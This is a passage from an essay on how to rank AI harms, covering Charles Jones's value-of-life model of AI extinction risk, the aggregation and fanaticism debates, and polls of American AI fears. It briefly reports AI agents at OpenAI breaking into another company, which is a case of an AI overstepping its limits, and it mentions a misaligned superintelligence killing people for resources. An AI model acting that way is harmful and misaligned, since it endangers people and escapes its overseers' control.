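In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life to extinction. He begins with Covid, a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people cut back their economic activity in response. Many experts think the existential risk from AI is at least as large as that mortality rate. Jones admits that the analogy is limited, partly because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

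He then multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death, which gives $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000), but it would remove a 1% risk of losing perhaps 40 years of life. Spread over twenty years, it is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it.

To allow for this, Jones built a model where society spends a share $s$ of its GDP on safety every year for $T$ years and then faces a single risk of extinction. His formula for that risk can be written as

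$$\delta(s) = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right]$$

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_0$ | Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| $\varphi$ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| $\xi$ | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| $T$ | Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
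| Value of life | What one person's survival is worth | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

Spending more on safety leaves people less to live on, and each further cut hurts more than the last. Jones calculates the share of GDP at which another dollar spent on safety would hurt people as much as it helped them. In the baseline case, this is 15.8% a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 23.2% if the starting risk is 2%.

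Jones also ran ten million simulations with parameters drawn from the ranges in the table. The optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In Gilson (2026), an article for Stanford's business school, Jones puts the right amount at 1% of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

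All of these results exclude people not yet born. Adding one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones's case for spending doesn't depend on this addition, so someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing can still accept his argument.

His percentages look too high, though, even on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. In the equations, the fall in risk seems to be based on ten years of spending, but only one year seems to be counted as a cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero. Even giving up one full year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, worth $25,000.

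A simpler calculation still supports part of his conclusion. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. This reduction is two and a half times what the baseline assumes for the same money. Nobody knows whether safety spending works that well, but such a reduction seems achievable, and the calculation still leaves out future generations.

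Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a larger figure from another model. They find that a planner acting for everyone would pay at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the risk, even at AI experts' lowest estimates of it. This figure is the value of avoiding the risk, and it doesn't show that any amount of spending could do so.

### What governments pay to stop asteroids

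*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones, compares his figures with US spending on asteroid defence. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier puts the total cost of the American programme at a generous $3 billion and guesses that it has halved the risk of an asteroid devastating the country. Over ten years, that would lower each American's risk of death by 0.0012 percentage points and prevent about 4,100 expected deaths in a population of 340 million, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million.

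Her estimate is rough because she assumes that every dollar reduced the risk by the same amount. She suggests several reasons why the spending is so low. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may misjudge very small probabilities. Countries can also leave others to pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Only the first reason would make extinction less severe. The others would explain why governments spend too little on preventing it, and there is some evidence for them. In a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, yet most countries spend no meaningful amount on it.

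In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York doubts the comparison with Covid because the pandemic's deaths and costs were much better defined. He also questions whether anyone can separate spending on AI safety from slowing AI down, since most safety proposals would affect the pace of AI development. If they do slow it down, their cost includes the loss from delayed benefits.

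Others question the risk itself. The economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligent system would kill people only if they threatened its existence, and that people won't threaten something so valuable to them. This addresses one reason a system might kill people, but it could also do so to take the resources they live on. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. These arguments are reasons to lower $\delta_0$, but not to change the value of a life.

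A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that some charities can save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of Jones's figure. This low cost is a reason to fund those charities first, but it doesn't affect how bad a death is.

### The test cases in dollars

Cases 1 and 2 are already in dollars. For surveillance and censorship, we can avoid choosing a price by using a break-even calculation. It finds the price at which two harms would be equal, and the reader can then judge whether the real loss is likely to be larger or smaller. *The Green Book 2026* calls such a figure a "switching value" and recommends it for benefits that officials can't express in money.

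| Case | Total in dollars | What would make it equal to case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job loss | $100 billion | – |
| 2. Copyright | $12.5 billion | Eight times the loss per creator |
| 3. Surveillance | Unknown | $10,000 per resident over five years |
| 4. Censorship | Unknown | $1,000 per user over five years |
| 5. Extinction | $820 trillion, at a 1% chance | A chance of 1.2 in a million |

To match case 1, censorship would have to cost each user $200 a year. If the filter blocks nine or ten of each user's answers a year, as in the earlier example, that is about $21 per blocked answer. This seems high for people who can find the answer elsewhere, though perhaps not for someone who needs to know whether the police are looking for her. To match copyright erosion, censorship would have to cost each user only $125 over five years, or about $2.60 per blocked answer.

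The $10,000 for surveillance is an average, and the real losses would be very uneven. If 9.9 million residents lose $1,000 each, the other 100,000 would have to lose about $900,000 each for case 3 to match case 1. That is plausible for someone who spends years in prison for organising a strike, but much too high for someone who only stops going to meetings.

The estimated cost of extinction in dollars depends on the value assigned to each life. An American figure is too high for the whole world, because people with less money pay less to avoid risks. Lashkari cites research suggesting that when income falls by 10%, the value of a statistical life falls by 5 to 10%. World income per person is roughly a sixth of the American level, so a worldwide value would be about $1.7 million to $4 million.

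| Value of one life | Where the value comes from | Chance at which extinction equals case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation, 2025 | 0.9 in a million |
| $10 million | Jones | 1.2 in a million |
| $4 million | Worldwide, high estimate | 3 in a million |
| $1.7 million | Worldwide, low estimate | 7 in a million |
| $0.75 million | US asteroid defence | 16 in a million |

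Even Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% (100 in a million) on the chance of extinction is above every figure in the last column. At the 1% chance in case 5, job loss would be the greater expected harm only if a life were worth less than about $1,220. Someone could reject this result by putting the chance of extinction below a few in a million, but disputing the value of a life would make little difference.

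The result does not hold for the worst version of job loss. Suppose that pay makes up half of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, and that workers everywhere lost all of it for twenty years. Discounted at 5% a year, the gross loss would be about $650 trillion. A 1% chance of extinction comes to $140 trillion to $330 trillion at the worldwide values, so certain and total job loss would rank higher. However, most of the gross loss would be a transfer, so the net loss could be far smaller.

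### What is privacy worth?

People ask far more to give up privacy than they would pay to gain it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

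The gap can be much wider in surveys. Winegar and Sunstein found in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019) that the median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, but would want $80 a month to give access to it. Over five years, these amounts come to $300 and $4,800. If the residents in case 3 felt the same way about cameras, their total loss would be $3 billion using the first figure and $48 billion using the second. Surveillance would then rank below copyright erosion or well above it, depending only on how the question was asked.

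Economists usually reply that the right question depends on who owns the thing to begin with. The baseline in case 3 is a city without face recognition, so residents are losing something they have. The analyst should therefore ask how much money they would accept to give it up, which favours the $48 billion figure. Neither survey figure is reliable, because the respondents were thinking about personal data, not police cameras on every street. *The Green Book 2026* also warns that answers about willingness to pay are often biased or inconsistent.

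WELLBYs avoid the problem because researchers can compare how satisfied people are in cities with and without the cameras, and don't have to mention a price. For case 3 to match case 1, constant surveillance would have to lower the average resident's satisfaction by 0.12 points, about a quarter of the effect of unemployment. A survey of several thousand people in each city could detect a difference of that size if the cities were otherwise alike. The break-even for censorship is only 0.012 points, which would take hundreds of thousands of respondents to detect. Neither survey would pick up harm that people don't know about, such as a scandal nobody reported.

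### Other objections to pricing harms

Money measures give less weight to the poor. If a life in a country with a sixth of American income is worth $1.7 million, a method that simply adds up dollars treats one American death as worse than five deaths there. Within the United States, the EPA avoids this by using the same value for everyone whatever their income. Between countries, economists can correct for it with weights, because an extra dollar matters more to someone who has few. *The Green Book 2026* gives a formula for British households:

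$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{median income in the country}}{\text{median income of the group}}\right)^{1.3}$$

A $100,000 loss then counts as about $246,000 for a household on half the median income and $41,000 for one on twice the median. This matters for case 1 because the table doesn't show whether AI displaces call-centre workers or lawyers. If we apply the same formula between countries, each death in the poorer country gets a weight of about 10 and counts as $17 million, more than an American death. The correction works, but the result depends heavily on the exponent, and officials must also report the unweighted figures.

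Another objection is that economists take prices from tiny risks and apply them to everyone's death. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death won't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, because she doesn't have it. At that price, all 8.2 billion deaths come to $82,000 trillion, far more than the world's total wealth. The reply is that case 5 involves a 1% risk over twenty years, not certain death. That is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is within the range that the EPA's rules typically deal with, up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

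The reply works for each person's own risk, but it doesn't show that extinction is only as bad as 8.2 billion separate deaths. Someone who buys a smoke detector assumes that her children and her country will outlive her if it fails. Her payment doesn't account for losing them too, so adding up such payments probably understates how bad extinction would be. Chevalier notes that some philosophers disagree, and a few doubt that extinction is bad at all.

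Critics also object to treating rights as goods for sale. Most countries forbid people to sell their votes, even when both sides agree, because the sale harms everyone else. A chatbot user might accept $50 to have a filter hide a minister's corruption, but that price covers none of the losses to other citizens who live under the minister. An economist could add those losses separately, but nobody has a good estimate of them for a whole country, and some people would refuse to name any price.

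Economists also reply that refusing to price something can make officials ignore it. *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* (Hirji) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives that its rules save by reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said that the estimates were too uncertain and that it still considers health, but it kept counting what the rules cost industry. A former official pointed out that it could have published a range instead. Cases 3 and 4 could be ignored in the same way in a table that gives dollar totals for the other three. A break-even price at least gives readers a number to dispute.

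## Ranking harms that share no common unit

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Someone comparing copyright erosion with censorship may likewise find that neither seems worse and that they don't seem equal, even with a break-even price.

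Two harms are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Such harms can sometimes still be ranked. Ten years in prison, for example, is clearly worse than a late royalty cheque. Raz's example raises the harder possibility that neither of two things is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Some philosophers use "incommensurable" only for this stronger case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

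The example uses the small-improvement argument, which also applies to harms. Suppose a reader has thought hard about cases 2 and 4 and can't call either one worse. If each creator's loss then rises from $5,000 a year to $5,100, the total grows by $250 million and case 2 is plainly worse than it was. Had the two cases been equally bad before, case 2 would now be worse than case 4. But a reader who couldn't rank them before probably still can't, so they weren't equally bad.

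Philosophers disagree about why some harms are hard to rank. Some think one harm really is worse, and that we would know which if we knew enough about both. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Worse" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because "bald" has no exact boundary.

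Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor. She thinks a small drop in creativity can't make a comparison impossible, so he can be compared with Michelangelo too, even though neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", like the argument that a man can't become bald because losing one hair never makes him bald.

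Which of these accounts is right matters little for ranking AI harms. Under all of them, a large change in either harm would settle a hard pair, but a small one would not. If the filter in case 4 covered one town for one day, anyone would rank copyright erosion as the worse harm. The accounts differ mainly on whether more research would help.

Raz also had an explanation for people who refuse to name a price at all. Someone offered money to leave their spouse for a month usually feels insulted. Raz thought refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He didn't claim that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then everyone who took the money would be acting against reason. A citizen could view her right to criticise the government the same way. But a finance ministry that can pay for retraining or privacy inspectors, but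 not both, still has to choose, whatever its officials think about putting a price on jobs or privacy.

### Can many small harms outweigh a grave one?

The filter in case 4 harms each user only slightly but affects 100 million of them. Whether that can be worse than a grave harm to a few people depends on whether and how harms to different people can be added up, which is called aggregation.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding up harms across people. He argues that enough mild headaches would be worse than one person's early death, which most people deny. Enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross extends this chain through worse injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C, so some number of headaches is worse than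 a death. Anyone who rejects this has to name a misfortune so bad that one case of it is worse than any number of cases of something only slightly milder.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses small risks to argue that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five of them on average. Five million people running that risk is, in turn, better than all of them having a headache for a day. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding the risk is worth $10 to each person, and many people would pay more than that to get rid of a day-long headache.

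T. M. Scanlon's best-known case supports the opposite conclusion. An accident in the transmitter room of a television station has crushed Jones's hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting won't make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones now, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined annoyance, however large it may be. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that most people would agree with Scanlon.

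Parfit gives the best objection to refusing to add up small benefits across people, and *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) explains his argument. Suppose we can give one person in a group of a million an extra year of life, or give everyone in the group an extra minute. Someone who won't add up the minutes chooses the year. If the choice comes up a million times, with a different person standing to gain the year each time, everyone ends up with one extra year when they could have had a million extra minutes, which is nearly two years. This is a serious problem for governments, which make this kind of choice repeatedly.

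#### Counting only the harms that are large enough

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes a middle position called limited aggregation, and Scanlon himself allowed something similar. Each person who stands to lose something has a claim, which is stronger the more she would lose and the worse off she would be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the strength of the claims that count on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

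"Strong enough" is hard to define. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests asking whether the person facing the smaller loss may put it before a stranger's larger one. Someone with one dose of a drug may use it to save herself from paraplegia even if a stranger then dies, but not to spare herself a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Mann (2026) also defends this view in a thesis. In a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, 64% agreed on both points, 4% agreed with Norcross on both, and 31% thought no number of either could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve notes that people interested in the question were probably more likely to respond.

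The test sorts the AI harms fairly well. Someone may arguably keep $100,000 rather than spend it to save a stranger's life, so the workers' losses in case 1 can probably be weighed against deaths. It would be wrong to let a stranger die to get ten more chatbot answers a year, so the milder version of case 4 can't be weighed against deaths, no matter how many users it affects. Each creator's $25,000 loss in case 2 is borderline.

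Limited aggregation has the awkward consequence, though, that merging two choices can reverse the verdict on both. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, describes a hospital that can treat only one of two wards. In the first pair of wards, one patient is dying and five others will each lose a limb. Hart assumes that four lost limbs are as bad as a death, so the hospital should save the limbs. In the second pair, a hundred patients face paraplegia and a thousand will each lose a finger. If four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia, the hospital should save the fingers. Now the managers merge the dying patient's ward with the paraplegia ward, and the limb ward with the finger ward. Lost fingers don't count against a death, so the thousand fingers drop out, and the hospital should treat the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia.

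Hart replies that combining things often changes how they compare. A football team whose players are each better than their opposite numbers can still lose to a team that plays well together. This makes the result less strange, but it remains a problem for ranking AI harms. Each of the five harms combines large and small losses, so how two of them compare could depend on how those losses are grouped. Limited aggregation can also produce circular rankings, so there may be no consistent order for all five.

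Risk makes harms harder to compare. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. The first option saves 100 lives, and the second saves 800 on average. Most versions of limited aggregation favour the Texans. On one popular version, each New Yorker has only a ten-thousandth of a claim against death, which is too small to count.

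Francis thinks this version can't be right. Suppose a lottery will certainly kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers, and we can either stop it or save one Californian. Each New Yorker again faces a one-in-10,000 chance, but it would be absurd to let 800 people die to save one.

This dispute affects case 5 less than one might expect. Jones values avoiding a 1% chance of death at $100,000, the same amount each worker loses in case 1, and case 5 involves 8,200 times as many people. Even someone who discounts each person's claim in proportion to its probability should therefore rank extinction higher. If the chance were 0.01%, each person's claim would fall to $1,000, and someone who discounts this way could reasonably dismiss it compared with a lost career.

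### Harms that always come first

A rule of lexical priority ranks harms the way a dictionary orders words, where the first letter decides and later letters matter only if the first ones are the same. If preventing extinction had lexical priority over preventing job loss, no amount of job loss could outweigh extinction.

A rule that preventing extinction always comes first is clear enough when we know what will happen. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that it fails when we don't. Almost every decision has some tiny effect on the chance of extinction. If the rule applies to any chance above zero, a government could never spend a dollar on retraining workers when the same dollar might make extinction a trillionth of a percentage point less likely. If the rule applies only when extinction is certain, it never applies, because nothing about the future is certain.

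The obvious compromise is to forbid an action, whatever its benefits, only if its chance of causing extinction is above a threshold, such as one in a million. But suppose two companies each plan to release a system with a 0.8-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Each release is below the threshold, so large benefits could justify it. Together the releases carry a risk of 1.6 in a million, which the rule forbids. So each company may release its system whether or not the other does, but they may not both do it. Huemer finds the same problem in criminal justice. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent might accept a conviction when guilt is 99% certain, but a court that convicts 1,000 people on that standard will punish about ten innocent people.

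Some philosophers have tried to preserve lexical priority with more elaborate decision theories. Giving extinction a very large but finite weight is simpler and avoids all of these results. But a large enough weight multiplied by a tiny probability can still outweigh everything else.

### When a tiny chance decides everything

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates the problem with two charities. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or she can fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a one in $10^{100}$ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. If she multiplies value by probability, the research ranks higher, and it would even if the bed nets saved a billion people.

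Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a guaranteed modest good. More exactly, for any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero and any value $v$, there is some value $V$ so large that an $\varepsilon$ chance of $V$ is better than a guaranteed $v$. The same reasoning applies to preventing harms.

Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting it is worse. His simplest argument uses a series of small steps. Most of us would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.9% chance of saving ten, and we might then give that up for a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.999 and the number of lives by ten, the chance is about one in 22,000 after 10,000 steps and less than one in $10^{43}$ after 100,000. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse one of the steps, turning down ten times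 as many lives because the chance is 0.1% lower. Norcross's argument about headaches has the same structure.

Wilkinson's other arguments address people who reject a step. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, they will sometimes have to prefer a minuscule benefit to an astronomical one because the minuscule one is very slightly more probable. They can avoid this only if their answer depends on the scale of the stakes. Economists often avoid fanaticism by capping value, so that each extra life adds less as the total grows. But then the value of saving someone today depends on how many good lives there have already been, and a donor choosing between charities might need to study ancient Egypt. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of this argument against recent objections.

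Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon put the cut-off at about one in 10,000 in the 18th century, and philosophers such as Bradley Monton have defended the general idea more recently. This proposal has the same weakness as Huemer's threshold. Suppose 1,000 separate faults in AI systems each carry a one-in-five-million chance of causing extinction. A regulator who ignores each of them leaves in place a total risk of about one in 5,000, which is above Buffon's cut-off. Applying the cut-off to the total risk partly fixes this, but someone then has to decide which risks to count together.

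#### Does the worry apply to extinction?

A 1% chance within twenty years is not tiny. It is several times an American's risk of dying on the road over the same period, and people regard seat belts as a reasonable precaution against that. Even Yann LeCun's upper limit of 0.01% is about one in 200,000 a year, and regulators often act on smaller risks.

If we count only people now alive, extinction can kill at most 8.2 billion people. A one-in-8.2-billion chance of it then equals one expected death, and lower probabilities soon become negligible. Fanaticism, where tiny probabilities dominate the ranking, arises only when the possible loss has no such limit, as it might if we count future generations. With Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outweighs the certain deaths of nearly ten million people.

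The more common mistake is to look at the wrong probability. If extinction is 1% likely but a particular grant has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it, the worry about fanaticism applies to the grant and not to the ranking of the harm. As a rough guide, the worry doesn't apply to extinction risks above one in 10,000. It is a serious objection below one in a billion, where the case for acting depends almost entirely on people who don't exist yet. Thoughtful people disagree about risks between those figures.

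### Ranking only the clear pairs

None of these disputes is likely to end soon, but we can still rank some of the harms. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that one thing is better than another if it would be irrational not to prefer it, and that the two are on a par if we could rationally prefer either. Applied to harms, this gives a partial ranking, in which one harm ranks above another only if every reasonable way of weighing them gives that order.

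Planners have a tool for finding such pairs, called multi-criteria decision analysis. It scores every option from 0 to 100 on several criteria and gives each criterion a weight. For the test cases, suitable criteria are the three parts of the UN severity test, so the overall score is

$$S = w_L L + w_N N + w_R R$$

where $L$ is the loss per person, $N$ the number of people, $R$ irremediability, and the weights add up to 100%.

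On the first two criteria, every 20 points represents a tenfold difference. The scale for loss per person runs from about $100 to death, and the scale for people affected runs from 100,000 to 10 billion. The table uses the harsher versions of cases 3 and 4, in which the police use the recordings against critics (case 3) and the state also blocks other sources (case 4). It assumes that the average resident loses a tenth as much as a displaced worker, and the average chatbot user a hundredth as much. Both fractions are guesses, and so are the scores for irremediability. The scores cover only severity, so the table treats extinction as if it were certain.

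| Case | Loss per person | People affected | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job loss | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 2. Copyright | 48 | 14 | 20 |
| 3. Surveillance | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| 4. Censorship | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 5. Extinction | 100 | 98 | 100 |

With these guesses, cases 1, 3 and 4 have the same total loss, because each has ten times as many victims as the one before and a tenth of the loss per person. Any difference in their ratings therefore comes from how the rater weighs large losses per person against large numbers of victims, and from whether the harm can be remedied.

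How much a criterion matters depends on the range of its scale, so asking how important each criterion is, as people often do, is a bad way to choose weights. Swing weights take the range into account. The rater compares moving from 0 to 100 on each criterion and gives 100 points to the move that makes the most difference. If going from a $100 loss to death seems as serious as going from 100,000 victims to 10 billion, both get 100. If going from fully repairable to irreparable seems half as serious, it gets 50. Dividing by the total of 250 gives weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. If all the harms affected between 1 million and 10 million people, the scale for victims would cover one tenfold step instead of five, and its 100 points should fall to 20.

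The next table shows the overall scores under those weights and two other sets. The second set gives more weight to large individual losses, as Scanlon might, and the third gives more to irremediability. The weights are in the same order as the criteria.

| Case | 40/40/20 | 70/10/20 | 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job loss | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| 2. Copyright | 29 | 39 | 24 |
| 3. Surveillance | 46 | 46 | 58 |
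| 4. Censorship | 42 | 30 | 46 |
| 5. Extinction | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Seven of the ten pairs keep the same order throughout. Extinction ranks above the other four harms, and job loss above copyright erosion, under any choice of weights, because the more severe harm in each pair scores higher on every criterion. Surveillance also stays above copyright erosion and censorship, but more extreme weights would change that. Censorship overtakes surveillance if the number of people gets more than half the weight, and copyright erosion can do so only if loss per person gets more than three-quarters.

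The order can reverse in three pairs: job loss and surveillance, job loss and censorship, and copyright erosion and censorship. A careful rater would therefore leave them unranked. Sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time, shows what would settle the order. If irremediability stays at 20% and the weight on loss per person rises, job loss passes censorship at about 43% and surveillance at 55%, and copyright erosion passes censorship at 58%. All three rankings therefore depend on how far large losses to a few people should count for more than small losses to many, the question that divides Norcross and Scanlon. Weights can only approximate their positions, though, because limited aggregation ignores small losses completely when something much worse is at stake.

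The scores need to be varied as well as the weights. In the milder version of case 3, loss per person and irremediability might both fall to 20, and in the milder version of case 4 they might fall to 0 and 10. All three sets of weights then give the same order: extinction, job loss, copyright erosion, surveillance, censorship. Copyright erosion leads surveillance by less than a point under two of the sets, so the two are nearly tied. Finding out what the police do with the recordings and what else people can read would therefore do more to settle the ranking than further argument about the weights.

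Extinction's rank can depend on how likely it is. A 1% chance takes 40 points off its score for loss per person, which brings it level with job loss on that criterion. It stays ahead on the other two, so it still ranks first on any reasonable weights. At 0.01%, it stays first on two sets of weights but falls to third, behind job loss and surveillance, on the set that favours large individual losses. On those weights, job loss overtakes it when the chance drops below about 0.04%. Someone who agrees with Francis would reject this calculation because it treats a small chance of death as a small loss.

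A partial ranking can also lead to bad choices if nobody keeps track of earlier decisions. On Amartya Sen's account of justified choice, a government may pick any option that is no worse than the others, so it may accept surveillance to avoid case 1's $100 billion of lost earnings. A year later it might accept $105 billion of lost earnings to get rid of the surveillance. Both decisions are permissible because surveillance and job loss are unranked at either sum, but together they leave the country $5 billion worse off than if it had accepted the job loss at the start. Broome's answer is that people may change their minds as long as they disown the earlier choice rather than endorse both. For a government, this means recording why it accepted one harm over another and checking that record before reversing the decision.

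## How the public ranks the harms, and why

The people who would live with the harms are an obvious choice to set the weights in a ranking like the one above, but pollsters rarely ask them which AI harm would be worst if it happened. Polls usually ask what people worry about, what they expect, what the government should treat as important, or which of several dangers bothers them most. The order of the harms depends heavily on the question.

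### What people worry about

For the largest survey, Anthropic (2026), YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents picked the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20, then rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Job loss came first, with 64% worried, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Surveillance was among the five most common fears, though fewer than half were worried about it. AI "going rogue" came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. By contrast, experts' most common top concern in the MIT FutureTech study was weapons and cyberattacks.

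Anthropic's percentages count anyone who chose 2 or higher out of 5 as worried, so they don't show which harm people fear more strongly. Suppose that everyone worried about job loss chose 2, everyone worried about rogue AI chose 5, and all the others chose 1. The average would then be 1.64 for job loss and 2.08 for rogue AI, even though more people worried about job loss. The real answers were probably less extreme.

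Job loss isn't the top AI fear in every survey. Chapman University in California asks Americans each year how much they fear a long list of things. In 2026, 51.9% of more than 1,200 respondents feared AI harming the political process and 49.7% feared it hurting the economy, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*. These ranked third and seventh among all fears, though the margin of error is too large to put places three to ten in a definite order. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, somewhere in the top 25 (Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*).

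Surveillance ranks higher in Chapman's survey than in Anthropic's. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025), 52.7% of respondents feared government tracking of personal data, 50.7% feared corporate tracking, and 49.2% feared AI replacing people in the workforce. These figures are close enough to call a tie. Some of the fear of tracking may be about older methods, since governments and companies can track people without AI.

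Pollsters ask much less about copyright and censorship. The closest result on copyright is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, which reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In that survey, 43% expected AI's effect on films, music and other creative arts over the next ten years to be negative, and 22% expected it to be positive. The question covers the quality of the work as well as the pay of the people who make it, so a negative answer doesn't necessarily show concern about copyright.

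There is little comparable evidence from outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Overall, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The paper also cites a European poll in which over 60% viewed AI and robots at work positively, so American fears about jobs may not be typical. All five countries surveyed are democracies. People living under a filter like the one in case 4 might rank censorship much higher, but they might also be afraid to tell a pollster.

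### How the question changes the order

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults what the US government's priorities on AI should be. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave these two goals a high priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Control ranks about level with jobs in this poll, whereas loss of control came last among Anthropic's 20 fears.

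Some of the change may be because AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company in July 2026. But a similar gap existed in 2025. A few weeks before Anthropic's survey began, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. So most people seem to have wanted precautions against a danger that only about a quarter said they worried about. These views are consistent, because people can want protection from a danger without worrying about it.

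"Human control" is also a much broader idea than preventing extinction. One respondent may have been thinking of a doctor checking a machine's diagnosis, and another of a system that kills everyone. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll also didn't have to say which goals they would give up, and most gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as well.

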